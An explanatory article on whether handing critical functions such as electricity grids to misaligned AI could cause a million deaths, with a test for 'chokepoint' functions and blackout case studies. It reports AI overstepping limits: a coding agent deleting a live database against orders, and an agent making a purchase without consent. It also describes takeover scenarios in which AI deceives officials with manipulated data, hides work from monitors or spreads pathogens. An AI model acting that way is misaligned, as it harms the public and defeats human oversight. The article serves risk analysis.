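# Which functions, if handed to AI, could allow a catastrophe without superintelligence

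## The argument that handing over key functions could be enough

Researchers who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually have one of two dangers in mind. People might misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon, or an AI system might pursue aims that clash with human interests and escape human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study, notes that accounts of lost control typically assume a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, or even a superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

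A less familiar argument does not assume superintelligence. In this scenario, people put an AI of roughly human ability in charge of something many lives depend on, such as an electricity grid, and the AI turns out to pursue the wrong aim. It could then cause a catastrophe without outwitting anyone, because it already has control. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. An "existential catastrophe" is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its future, so a failure could be a catastrophe and still fall far short of an existential one.

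### Ability and authority

Swoboda and colleagues set out the older account of AI catastrophe in five steps. First, nobody can specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so its aim will differ somewhat from theirs, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Second, almost any aim gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and protect that aim from change. Third, a system that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly and pass human ability within a short time, a possibility that I. J. Good described in 1965. Fourth, when people notice the trouble and try to correct the system or switch it off, it resists. Fifth, people lose because the system now surpasses them at planning, persuasion and much else.

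Sceptics answer that a machine can hurt people only through equipment that people let it reach. The psychologist Steven Pinker, discussing an all-powerful doomsday computer, advised simply not building one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that even a superintelligence would depend on humans for energy and chips until the whole economy ran by itself, and that it could do physical harm only with access to the right infrastructure. People would therefore pass many points at which they could stop. Swoboda and colleagues find most of these checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence would not need to be given access. They argue that it could hack into weapons facilities, make money on financial markets, manipulate people and copy itself to other machines.

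That reply is much weaker for a system of roughly human ability. Such a system might break into some networks, as human hackers do, but it could not be sure of getting past every checkpoint. Its most likely way through would be for people to let it pass. So the argument from delegation depends heavily on what people choose to hand over, because the authority they grant makes up for the ability the system lacks.

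### Misalignment, and the depth and breadth of delegation

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended, which requires no malice. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system an imperfect stand-in for the goal they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

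Delegation means giving an AI system authority over decisions or actions that people used to handle. Its depth is how much of that authority the AI holds in one function. A bakery buying flour can illustrate the five levels of depth.

1. The system advises. It looks at recent sales and suggests forty sacks. The owner decides, then phones the mill.
2. The system acts after approval. It writes the order and sends it when the owner presses a button.
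3. The system acts unless someone vetoes. The order goes out at six each evening if the owner has not cancelled it.
4. The system acts alone, with a working fallback. It orders whenever stocks run low and asks nobody. The owner still keeps the mill's number and a stock count, and could place tomorrow's order by hand.
5. The system acts alone, with no fallback. The mill now accepts orders only from software, the employee who knew the quantities has retired, and the only stock record sits inside the system.

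A program can do more harm at each level of handover even if its aim and abilities stay the same. Suppose developers trained a bakery's program to keep the flour bill low, as a stand-in for running the bakery well, and it starts choosing spoiled flour because that is cheaper. While the program only advises, the owner sees a strange suggestion and ignores it. Once it orders on its own, the spoiled flour reaches the ovens before anyone looks. If the bakery has also lost its fallback, the owner cannot switch the program off without closing the shop. Nobody dies in this example, because customers can buy bread elsewhere.

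The official level can also mislead. An owner who approves every order without reading it has kept a button and given up the decision.

Breadth of delegation is the number of functions across the economy and the state that people have handed to AI. It is separate from how independently AI performs each one. A country might let AI run one function entirely on its own and use it nowhere else, or use it in ten thousand offices only to give advice.

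### Carlsmith's premises

Some well-known work on misaligned AI does not assume superintelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand about as well as people do how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith chose this threshold partly because narrow systems can be dangerous too. His examples include a skilled hacker, a skilled virologist, and a system that is dangerous because it controls automated weapons.

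| Premise | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | Ability |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Usefulness, and the decision to deploy |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Aims, and the decision to deploy |
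| Some deployed systems meet situations in which they seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion. | Aims, and the situations in which people place them |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Ability, and how much of the world already runs without people |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | What makes the future valuable |

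Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the overall estimate. Carlsmith put 65% on the first, 80% on the second and 40% on the third, which comes to about 21%. His overall estimate was roughly 5%, which implies about 25% for the last three together. He called the numbers unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

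Only the first premise is purely about ability. The others also depend in several places on the authority people give AI. For example, Carlsmith defines deployment as the move from the laboratory into a position of real-world influence, which includes influence through people who follow the system's instructions. This move is often gradual, as people make many small decisions to give a system somewhat more say. The bakery owner who approves without reading fits this description.

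Carlsmith also describes how people live with agents who do not share their aims. He imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who is out for his money. This need not cause trouble if Carlsmith pays Bob for the work and does not give him access to the company bank account. Delegating a key function to AI is like giving Bob that access, which puts the money at risk even if he becomes no more cunning. Withholding access has limits, though, since Bob could still reach the account if he were good enough at hacking.

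Carlsmith expects factories, vehicles, weapons and electrical grids to be much easier for a misaligned system to control if they need no human labour. He notes that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated in this way by the time such systems exist.

Yet he also gives the best reason to doubt that delegation alone could be enough. He writes that misaligned systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but that the harm is limited by the power they already have, and that they will not fight back when people try to stop them. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. This objection is still mostly convincing for existential catastrophe, because even an enormous disaster leaves survivors who can take back control. It is weaker against a catastrophe of a million deaths. A system that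 already runs a country's power supply could do great harm without gaining any more power. Even if it does not resist, people can correct it only if they notice the problem in time and have another way to do its job.

Fallible and occasionally malicious people have always held dangerous posts, and institutions cope by dividing authority so that no one person's bad aims are enough to cause a catastrophe. Requiring ten officers to agree is a safeguard to the extent that they err independently. Copies of one AI system could defeat this safeguard, because they are likely to make the same mistake even without coordinating. Carlsmith suggests that copies may also coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do.

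Carlsmith sees strong pressures against handing over such posts. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that kills cats, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion in direct costs. He worries instead about systems that behave well throughout testing and prove very useful. Each company or government that deploys one takes a small risk with other people's lives, but may fall behind its rivals if it doesn't. He grants that pharmaceutical firms also compete fiercely without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, and he treats the outcome as an empirical question that depends on the industry. The outcome also depends on which function is handed over, since a grid operator and an army face different rivals and regulators.

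### Deployment as a risk factor in its own right

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them in an environment that gives them the opportunity. Three features of the environment matter most. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing. Access covers the channels through which it can affect the world, including an internet connection or outside software tools. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code or starting a payment. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

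The delegation argument goes further than they do. Their scenarios involve systems that actively undermine oversight, which they judged would take substantially greater capabilities than AI had when they published in February 2026. They treat over-reliance on AI as a separate, passive kind of lost control. In their account, all three conditions have to hold, and the environment affects how likely and how severe the outcome is. The delegation argument infers from their framework that a system in a sufficiently critical post could need less ability to cause a catastrophe, and this has to be argued function by function.

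In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) build on nearly the same scheme. They note that researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape control, what those capabilities consist of, and at what level they become dangerous. An outsider can more easily establish what a system is connected to, so Stix and colleagues look at its deployment context, its affordances (the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it) and its permissions. Affordances correspond to access in the International AI Safety Report. Deployment context is somewhat wider than criticality, because it covers both the setting and the use. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military setting but poses little danger, while one that helps the same army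 select targets is in what they call a high-stakes context.

A system needs both affordances and permissions to act. To post on a social media site, for example, it needs access to the site and permission to post. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

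They count a context as high-stakes if a malfunction there would have severe effects and if the setting has features, such as complexity and little time to respond, that make a malfunction likely to cascade. They suggest critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research as a first list. They chose the first two because both recur in published scenarios of lost control, and added AI research because of the attention that companies and researchers give it. The list therefore reflects what specialists fear, and nobody had tested whether a failure in each setting would be catastrophic.

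Neither scheme has a separate entry for whether people kept the means to do the job themselves. In the bakery, a system that acts alone can have exactly the same access and permissions whether or not the owner's stock count is kept in reserve, so inspecting the software would not reveal whether that fallback exists.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to wear down limits on AI systems' access and permissions over time. Society would then reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. People could bring this about by their own choices, without any scheming by the AI. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger. They conclude that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of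 control, but the argument is theoretical and they attach no probability to any scenario. It assumes that nobody can guarantee a system will never fail, which is true of every technology, and how bad a failure would be depends on the function.

The functions that might be dangerous enough are chokepoint functions, whose stoppage or misuse could by itself cause a catastrophe or give control of other functions that could. It is unclear how many of them people would have to hand over. One or two might suffice if the delegation went deep enough. Or the danger might come only when people hand over many functions, as in Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" and later writing on gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence little by little as AI takes on more of the work of running a society.

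## How to test whether a function is a chokepoint

Most functions could go wrong in an AI's hands without killing many people, as in the bakery example. To find the exceptions, an analyst has to ask how many people depend on the function, how long they could manage without it, and what irreversible actions its operator could take. The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of thresholds, survey results and experiments from the works it names, none of which proposes the whole test.

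The analyst sets a threshold of harm, lists candidate functions, asks three questions about each, and then finds out how far people have already handed it to AI and whether they could take it back. A function can be a chokepoint even if AI only advises on it, in which case the analyst has identified a function to be careful about handing over. The last step can lead the analyst to revise an earlier answer, because the time needed to restore a function depends on whether anyone still knows how to run it.

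### Step 1: set the threshold of harm

The threshold for catastrophe determines which functions pass the later steps of the test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, defines a harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a civilisational scale to something harder to measure, such as democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because estimates already put the yearly damage from some AI risks above that.

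These thresholds mark unequal amounts of harm. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold values a life at $100,000, so a market crash that killed nobody would rank alongside an epidemic that killed a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A test for chokepoints works better with deaths alone, so the threshold here stays at a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

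Stix and colleagues measure lost control on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to halt the harm it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. They found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. The costs ran from $30 billion to about $550 trillion, their figure for extinction.

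Stix and colleagues call anything that does less than about $1.4 billion in damage a deviation, and everything between that and an existential catastrophe a "bounded" loss of control. That range includes both local disasters and world wars, so it is too wide to identify chokepoints. Their persistence scale also adds less than it seems to. They could not estimate its cost separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both scales, which puts every scenario on one diagonal line. Persistence is still worth measuring, but in days of restoration time, including the time to restore other systems that failed as a result.

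At the strictest, an analyst could count only human extinction as a catastrophe. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* by Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

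They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. For nuclear war, they supposed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. They still expected survivors, because people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer called the result cataclysmic, and it would pass a threshold of a million deaths many times over.

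Their estimate is a probability, since Vermeer wrote only that such a war would "most likely" fall short of extinction. Stix and colleagues, however, count a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of farming as an existential catastrophe. Both can be right, because people might survive but never rebuild.

The RAND team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach afterwards. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to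 see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length.

Heating the climate enough to cause extinction also turned out to be physically possible. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

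In all three cases, the AI would need to meet four conditions:

- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection.
- It can keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

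Much of this list is unnecessary for a catastrophe that kills a million people. An AI that runs a vital supply could cause that many deaths unintentionally while pursuing some other aim. It would not have to outlast its maintainers, because the deaths would come long before society collapsed. It might still have to hide a slow-acting fault, but where the harm is quick, it would not have to persuade anyone, because people would already have given it the authority to act. The remaining condition is control of a physical system, which the AI gains when people delegate the function to it.

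An extinction threshold would also miss outcomes in which people survive with no say over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, possibly amid material prosperity. They warn that avoiding one of these does not mean avoiding the others. They also treat a claim of severe disruption as much weaker than a claim of any of the three, and meeting a threshold of a million deaths would show only severe disruption.

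### Step 2: list the candidates

Government lists of critical infrastructure and functions are a sensible place to start looking for chokepoints. In 2013 a US presidential directive named sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, food and agriculture, financial services and health care. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed 55 national critical functions, which are activities, such as generating electricity, rather than industries. The bar for these lists is much lower than for a chokepoint, because they include functions whose loss would seriously weaken the country, such as running elections.

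The survey by Saeri and colleagues is another source of candidates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The survey covered 24 AI risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, participants scored the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy on a five-point scale. Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable, while agriculture, manufacturing, and hotels and restaurants ranked low.

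The ranking roughly shows where AI already has influence, not which functions are chokepoints, so it is more useful for Step 4. Saeri and colleagues report that the sectors with low scores tended to be those that use less AI, and one participant explained the high scores by how deeply AI was embedded in important decisions. Farming ranked low even though everyone depends on it for food. The information sector ranked high partly because of disinformation and loss of privacy, which rarely kill people directly.

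The experts also estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misalignment. The figure for misalignment fell to 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Over-reliance on AI, the risk closest to delegation, ranked twentieth for severity and eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

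These numbers are weak evidence about mass death. Participants could rate an outcome "catastrophic" because of financial losses or damage to institutions, so nobody can tell how much of each percentage refers to a million deaths. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and some had put themselves forward. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, in one case 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief and caution against reading them as calibrated frequencies.

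Stix and colleagues' list of high-stakes settings adds the military and AI research. RAND's finding on disease adds biological manufacturing, meaning the plants that grow and process living material to make products such as vaccines. A stoppage there would affect patients, but misuse is the larger danger. Turning a harmful design into an epidemic takes a long series of physical steps, and the RAND team thought an AI could complete them only with help from people or with generally capable robots. A plant run by AI alone could provide some of that physical help. Reaching the threshold of a million deaths would also require neither near-total lethality nor hunting down isolated survivors.

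*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects that an AI could hire or persuade people to do the physical work. If so, keeping AI out of biological manufacturing would still leave that route open. Using people would be harder for the AI, since it would have to find willing ones and keep them from realising what they were making.

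### Step 3: ask three questions about each function

#### Does a stoppage kill?

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

**Deaths = people dependent × daily death rate × (restoration time − buffer time)**

The daily death rate is the number of extra deaths per person per day once the buffer has run out. If the buffer lasts at least as long as the restoration, the bracket counts as zero and there are no extra deaths.

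In a hypothetical country, 50 million people depend on some supply. Households and depots hold enough for 5 days, and engineers need 12 days to restore the supply without the AI, which leaves a gap of 7 days. During the gap, there are 2 extra deaths a day per 100,000 people, which roughly doubles the ordinary death rate. That makes 1,000 extra deaths a day and 7,000 in all.

That would be a national tragedy, but it falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than 140. At the same daily rate, the gap would have to last 1,000 days to kill a million people. The table shows how that duration changes with the other numbers.

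| People dependent | Extra deaths per 100,000 a day | Gap needed for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2 | 1,000 days |
| 50 million | 20 | 100 days |
| 50 million | 200 | 10 days |
| 1 billion | 2 | 50 days |

So a function whose stoppage causes a low death rate can still be a chokepoint if a large part of the world relies on it. By the same formula, preparation saves lives in the invented country at a rate of 1,000 for each extra day of stocks or each day that engineers cut from the repair.

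The formula's weakness is that it assumes a constant death rate. In the first days, a stoppage kills mainly people who were already frail. Later it reaches healthy people as their reserves run down, and disease and disorder may follow. Suppose the death rate in the invented country doubles every week. There are still 7,000 deaths in the first week, but 14,000 in the second and 28,000 in the third. The total passes a million on the fiftieth day of the gap, a twentieth of the time the formula implies.

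Weekly doubling is an assumption chosen to show the effect, and the true curve could be steeper or flatter. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that the economic cost of a blackout rises with its length, but the total would rise even at a constant daily cost, so we can't tell from this how quickly deaths would accelerate. The death rate could also fall as people ration what they have, move away, improvise repairs and get help from neighbouring countries, and engineers usually restore a function in some places before others. The formula is therefore reasonable for gaps of a few days. For a gap of several weeks, an analyst needs evidence from real stoppages before judging whether the function is a chokepoint.

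It also treats each function as if everything else still worked. Repair crews need fuel, food and telephones, so if a shared fault stopped several functions at once, each would take longer to restore.

#### Can an irreversible act take effect before anyone can veto it?

Some functions, such as launching missiles, are dangerous because of what they can do while running perfectly. The formula is no use here, because nobody can restore what the act has destroyed. Instead, the analyst has to compare the time between the AI's decision and the moment its effect becomes irreversible with the time a person needs to notice the decision, understand it and stop it. If the person needs longer, they have a formal veto but can't use it in time. For example, the bakery owner, who can cancel the flour order until six each evening, has time to veto an order the program drafts in the morning but almost no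 chance to veto one it drafts a few seconds before six.

AI systems have already acted without their users' permission on a small scale. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that erased a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing. They also describe a user who asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions. Neither mistake was close to a catastrophe, but they show that training a system to ask permission is a weaker safeguard than a barrier the system cannot pass.

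Whether a veto works also depends on what the person can see. In one of the RAND team's nuclear scenarios, an AI deceives decision-makers with manipulated technical data or signals. An officer deceived this way could have plenty of time and still approve the wrong act. The analyst should therefore check whether the person with the veto has instruments whose readings do not pass through the AI.

The harm is roughly the damage from one act multiplied by the number of acts the AI can complete before someone stops it. In one of RAND's scenarios, an AI releases a contagious pathogen. This may take a single act, which people discover only when patients fall ill and the pathogen is already spreading on its own. In another, an AI heats the climate with hundreds of megatons of gas, and it would have to hide the production from international monitors throughout. By this measure, biological manufacturing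 is a stronger candidate than chemical manufacturing, even though RAND's team was surer that the gases could cause extinction.

#### Does it give leverage over other functions?

A function can also be a chokepoint because of what it controls. To find out, an analyst can list the functions that need something from it and ask whether they could get the same thing elsewhere. The analyst can then check whether the operator is able to supply some users while refusing others. If the operator can only cut off everyone at once, the threat is a weak way to apply pressure, because carrying it out hurts allies as well as opponents. AI research gives a different kind of leverage, because whoever runs it can influence later AI systems.

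Leverage counts towards the threshold only if it reaches a function whose stoppage or misuse could itself cause a catastrophe. Each step in that chain needs its own evidence, since evidence for one step does not support the whole chain, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about AI disasters in general. For example, a payment system might influence a food distributor, but the distributor might be able to deliver on credit for months.

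The Existential Risk Observatory argues that taking control of a population can require very few deaths. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory uses this case to argue against RAND that an AI seeking power would only have to convince people that resistance was pointless, and could then decide their fate later.

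The example supports the view that pressure can work without mass killing, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that runs a single function. The German army could bomb the next city and had troops to occupy the country. An AI that controlled one supply would need a threat it could repeat and a way to prevent people from disconnecting it during negotiations. Delegating the function does not give it either ability.

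### Step 4: find the present depth, and whether people could reverse it

A function that passes Step 3 is dangerous only to the extent that people have handed it to AI, so the analyst needs to know which of the five levels of depth describes it now. The official level may not match actual practice. Better evidence includes how often people reject the AI's proposals, how long they spend on each one, and when they last ran the function without the AI.

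Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may retain decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Whether people could reverse the arrangement also depends partly on keeping spare equipment, records and the legal right to take over, but all of these are of little use if nobody remembers how to do the job.

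Several studies suggest that skills do fade, and *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) brings some of them together. In a 2025 study, 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, was 21% lower in relative terms than before. This comparison can't show that the AI caused the whole drop, since patients and workloads may also have changed.

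In one study that Park and colleagues cite, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator after long reliance on the autopilot, although their manual flying had held up well. If the same is true elsewhere, operators might still know how to work the controls but have lost the ability to judge what is happening. Observing them in routine conditions would not expose the problem.

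Evidence from classrooms has limited relevance. Students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 17% lower on unassisted exams than students without it, but they may never have learned the material. In the same study, a version that gave hints and withheld the answers eliminated the gap.

Park and colleagues go beyond these findings and build a mathematical model of dependence. One equation describes human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and another describes the share of work that people delegate. In words, the equation for skill is:

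**Change in skill = learning rate × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × (1 − delegation) − forgetting rate × skill × delegation**

In the model, people learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and more again when others are delegating. These rules produce two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose the skill.

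Park and colleagues then simulated populations faced with AI of different abilities, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80. Human skill fell to about 0.59 at an AI ability of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90, and to 0.05 at 0.95. They conclude that dependence becomes practically irreversible above a critical threshold near 0.85. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the simulation's settings.

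This threshold is based on very little data. For medicine, education, navigation and aviation, Park and colleagues chose each field's forgetting rate to match a single observed decline. Almost any downward curve can fit one point, and they acknowledge that these fits leave no degrees of freedom to test the model. Some inputs are also rough. They treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill, and they derive a 30% decline in spatial memory from its correlation with satellite navigation use.

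Their larger test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of fifteen-year-olds, across 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in the scores. But it uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. The test also covers only the equation for skill and does not include the ability of AI, so the threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation and from settings the researchers chose, such as the assumption that AI can cover 70% of tasks.

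By their own measure, which compares exam and coding scores with those of human experts, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold applied directly to the world, people would have been growing dependent on AI since then. But a high score on a medical licensing exam is a poor measure of how well a system could run a hospital, and an even poorer measure of how well it could run a power grid.

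Irreversibility is also largely an assumption. Park and colleagues say that recovery from near-zero skill would take far longer than institutions can plan for, on a timescale of 100 divided by the learning rate. That figure reflects how slowly learning starts, but in their equation each bit of recovered skill speeds up the next. If people stopped using the AI completely, the equation implies that skill would rise from near zero to half its full level in about 4.6 divided by the learning rate, roughly 20 times sooner. In the model, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating after they have lost it. They might have no choice if stopping the AI meant stopping a function that keeps them alive.

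The model describes average skill across a population, but a function needs a certain number of competent people. A country with a few hundred engineers who practise regularly might be able to run a system by hand even if everyone else had forgotten how. In the simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. That figure is only as reliable as the model, but the effect is in the same direction as in the classroom study, where students who had to do some of the work themselves kept their ability.

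The most useful measurement therefore comes from a drill in which staff run the function without the AI under realistic conditions and someone records how long it takes. That time then goes into the formula. Suppose the engineers in the invented country have retired, and their successors would need 60 days to restore the supply instead of 12. With the same 5 days of stocks, the gap grows from 7 days to 55. At a constant death rate, 55,000 people would die. If the rate doubles every week, about 1.7 million would die, and the loss of skill has turned an ordinary function into a chokepoint.

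## Electricity grids

Electricity is a good first function to test because almost everything else that keeps people alive needs it, and grid operators already rely on machines that act faster than any person could. Investigators have also studied several large blackouts in detail, so there is evidence about how long power takes to return and how many people die before it does.

### How operators keep a grid running

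A grid connects power stations to homes and businesses through high-voltage lines. Batteries can store only a small part of the electricity a grid uses, so power stations have to generate it almost at the moment people use it. Operators judge the balance between supply and demand by the grid's frequency, the rate at which its alternating current cycles, which should be very close to 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls, and when supply exceeds demand, it rises. A large change in either direction can make turbines vibrate enough to damage them.

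Four mechanisms protect the balance, at different speeds:

- **Governors** on individual generators measure the frequency where they are and adjust output within seconds.
- **Automatic generation control**, a central computer system, then raises or lowers the output of selected plants to bring the frequency back to normal.
- **Operators** in a control room start more plants or call on large customers who have agreed to use less. As a last resort they order "load shedding", in which local companies disconnect blocks of customers.
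- **Protective relays** disconnect a line, a generator or a group of customers when a reading passes a fixed limit. They can do this in a fraction of a second, without waiting for anyone's approval.

Operators also have to keep the voltage within limits across the network. They do this partly with reactive power, the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in equipment. It can't travel far on heavily loaded lines, so generators and other devices have to supply it locally. Too little can make the voltage collapse, and too much can raise it enough to damage insulation.

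One failure can spread because electricity flows along every available path. If a line fails, its current moves at once to the remaining lines and heats them, which makes them expand and sag. A line that sags too close to a tree short-circuits and disconnects too, and the other lines then carry even more. The main defence is the "N-1" rule, which requires operators to run the grid so that it can survive losing its most important line or generator. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), operators had at most 30 minutes after such a loss to make the grid ready for the next one.

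### Restarting after a total blackout

Operators can't simply switch a dead grid back on, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Crews begin with "black start" generators, which need no outside supply and are often at hydroelectric dams. One of these sends power along a line to a larger station, which then starts up and supplies some nearby customers.

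This forms a small electrical island, which crews enlarge step by step. If they reconnect too many customers at once, the frequency drops and the generators may shut down again, but with too few, the lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Once several islands are stable, operators match their frequencies and join them. Where a neighbouring grid still has power, crews can also work inwards from the border.

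All this takes hours or days if the equipment has survived. It could take much longer if many large transformers were destroyed. These raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near towns. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a large one at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. Utilities can replace a few with spares or with transformers moved from less important places, but the loss of many could leave whole regions with rationed power for years.

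### Three blackouts

In August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified four groups of causes. Those responsible for the grid in Ohio did not understand its weaknesses, did not know what was happening to it on the afternoon of the blackout, and had not trimmed trees near the lines. The regional bodies that were supposed to oversee them lacked adequate diagnostic tools.

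The timing of the blackout matters for any system that relies on a human veto. Computers in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, began to fail at 14:14, and its operators lost their alarms without realising it. Three of the company's main lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57. For part of that time the situation was abnormal but still manageable. Another major line disconnected shortly before 16:06, and by 16:12 much of the Northeast had broken up into separate electrical islands. So people had well over an hour to prevent the blackout but did not know they needed to, and they had only minutes left once the danger was obvious.

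Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, roughly one for every 100,000 residents.

The Texas blackouts of February 2021 were mainly a failure of supply. During a severe cold spell, equipment froze at power stations and gas production fell sharply, which left many gas-fired stations short of fuel. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the inquiry by the US energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards, found that 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures the plants were supposed to withstand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because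 of the outages. The causes included hypothermia, existing illnesses made worse by the cold, and carbon monoxide poisoning as people tried to keep warm.

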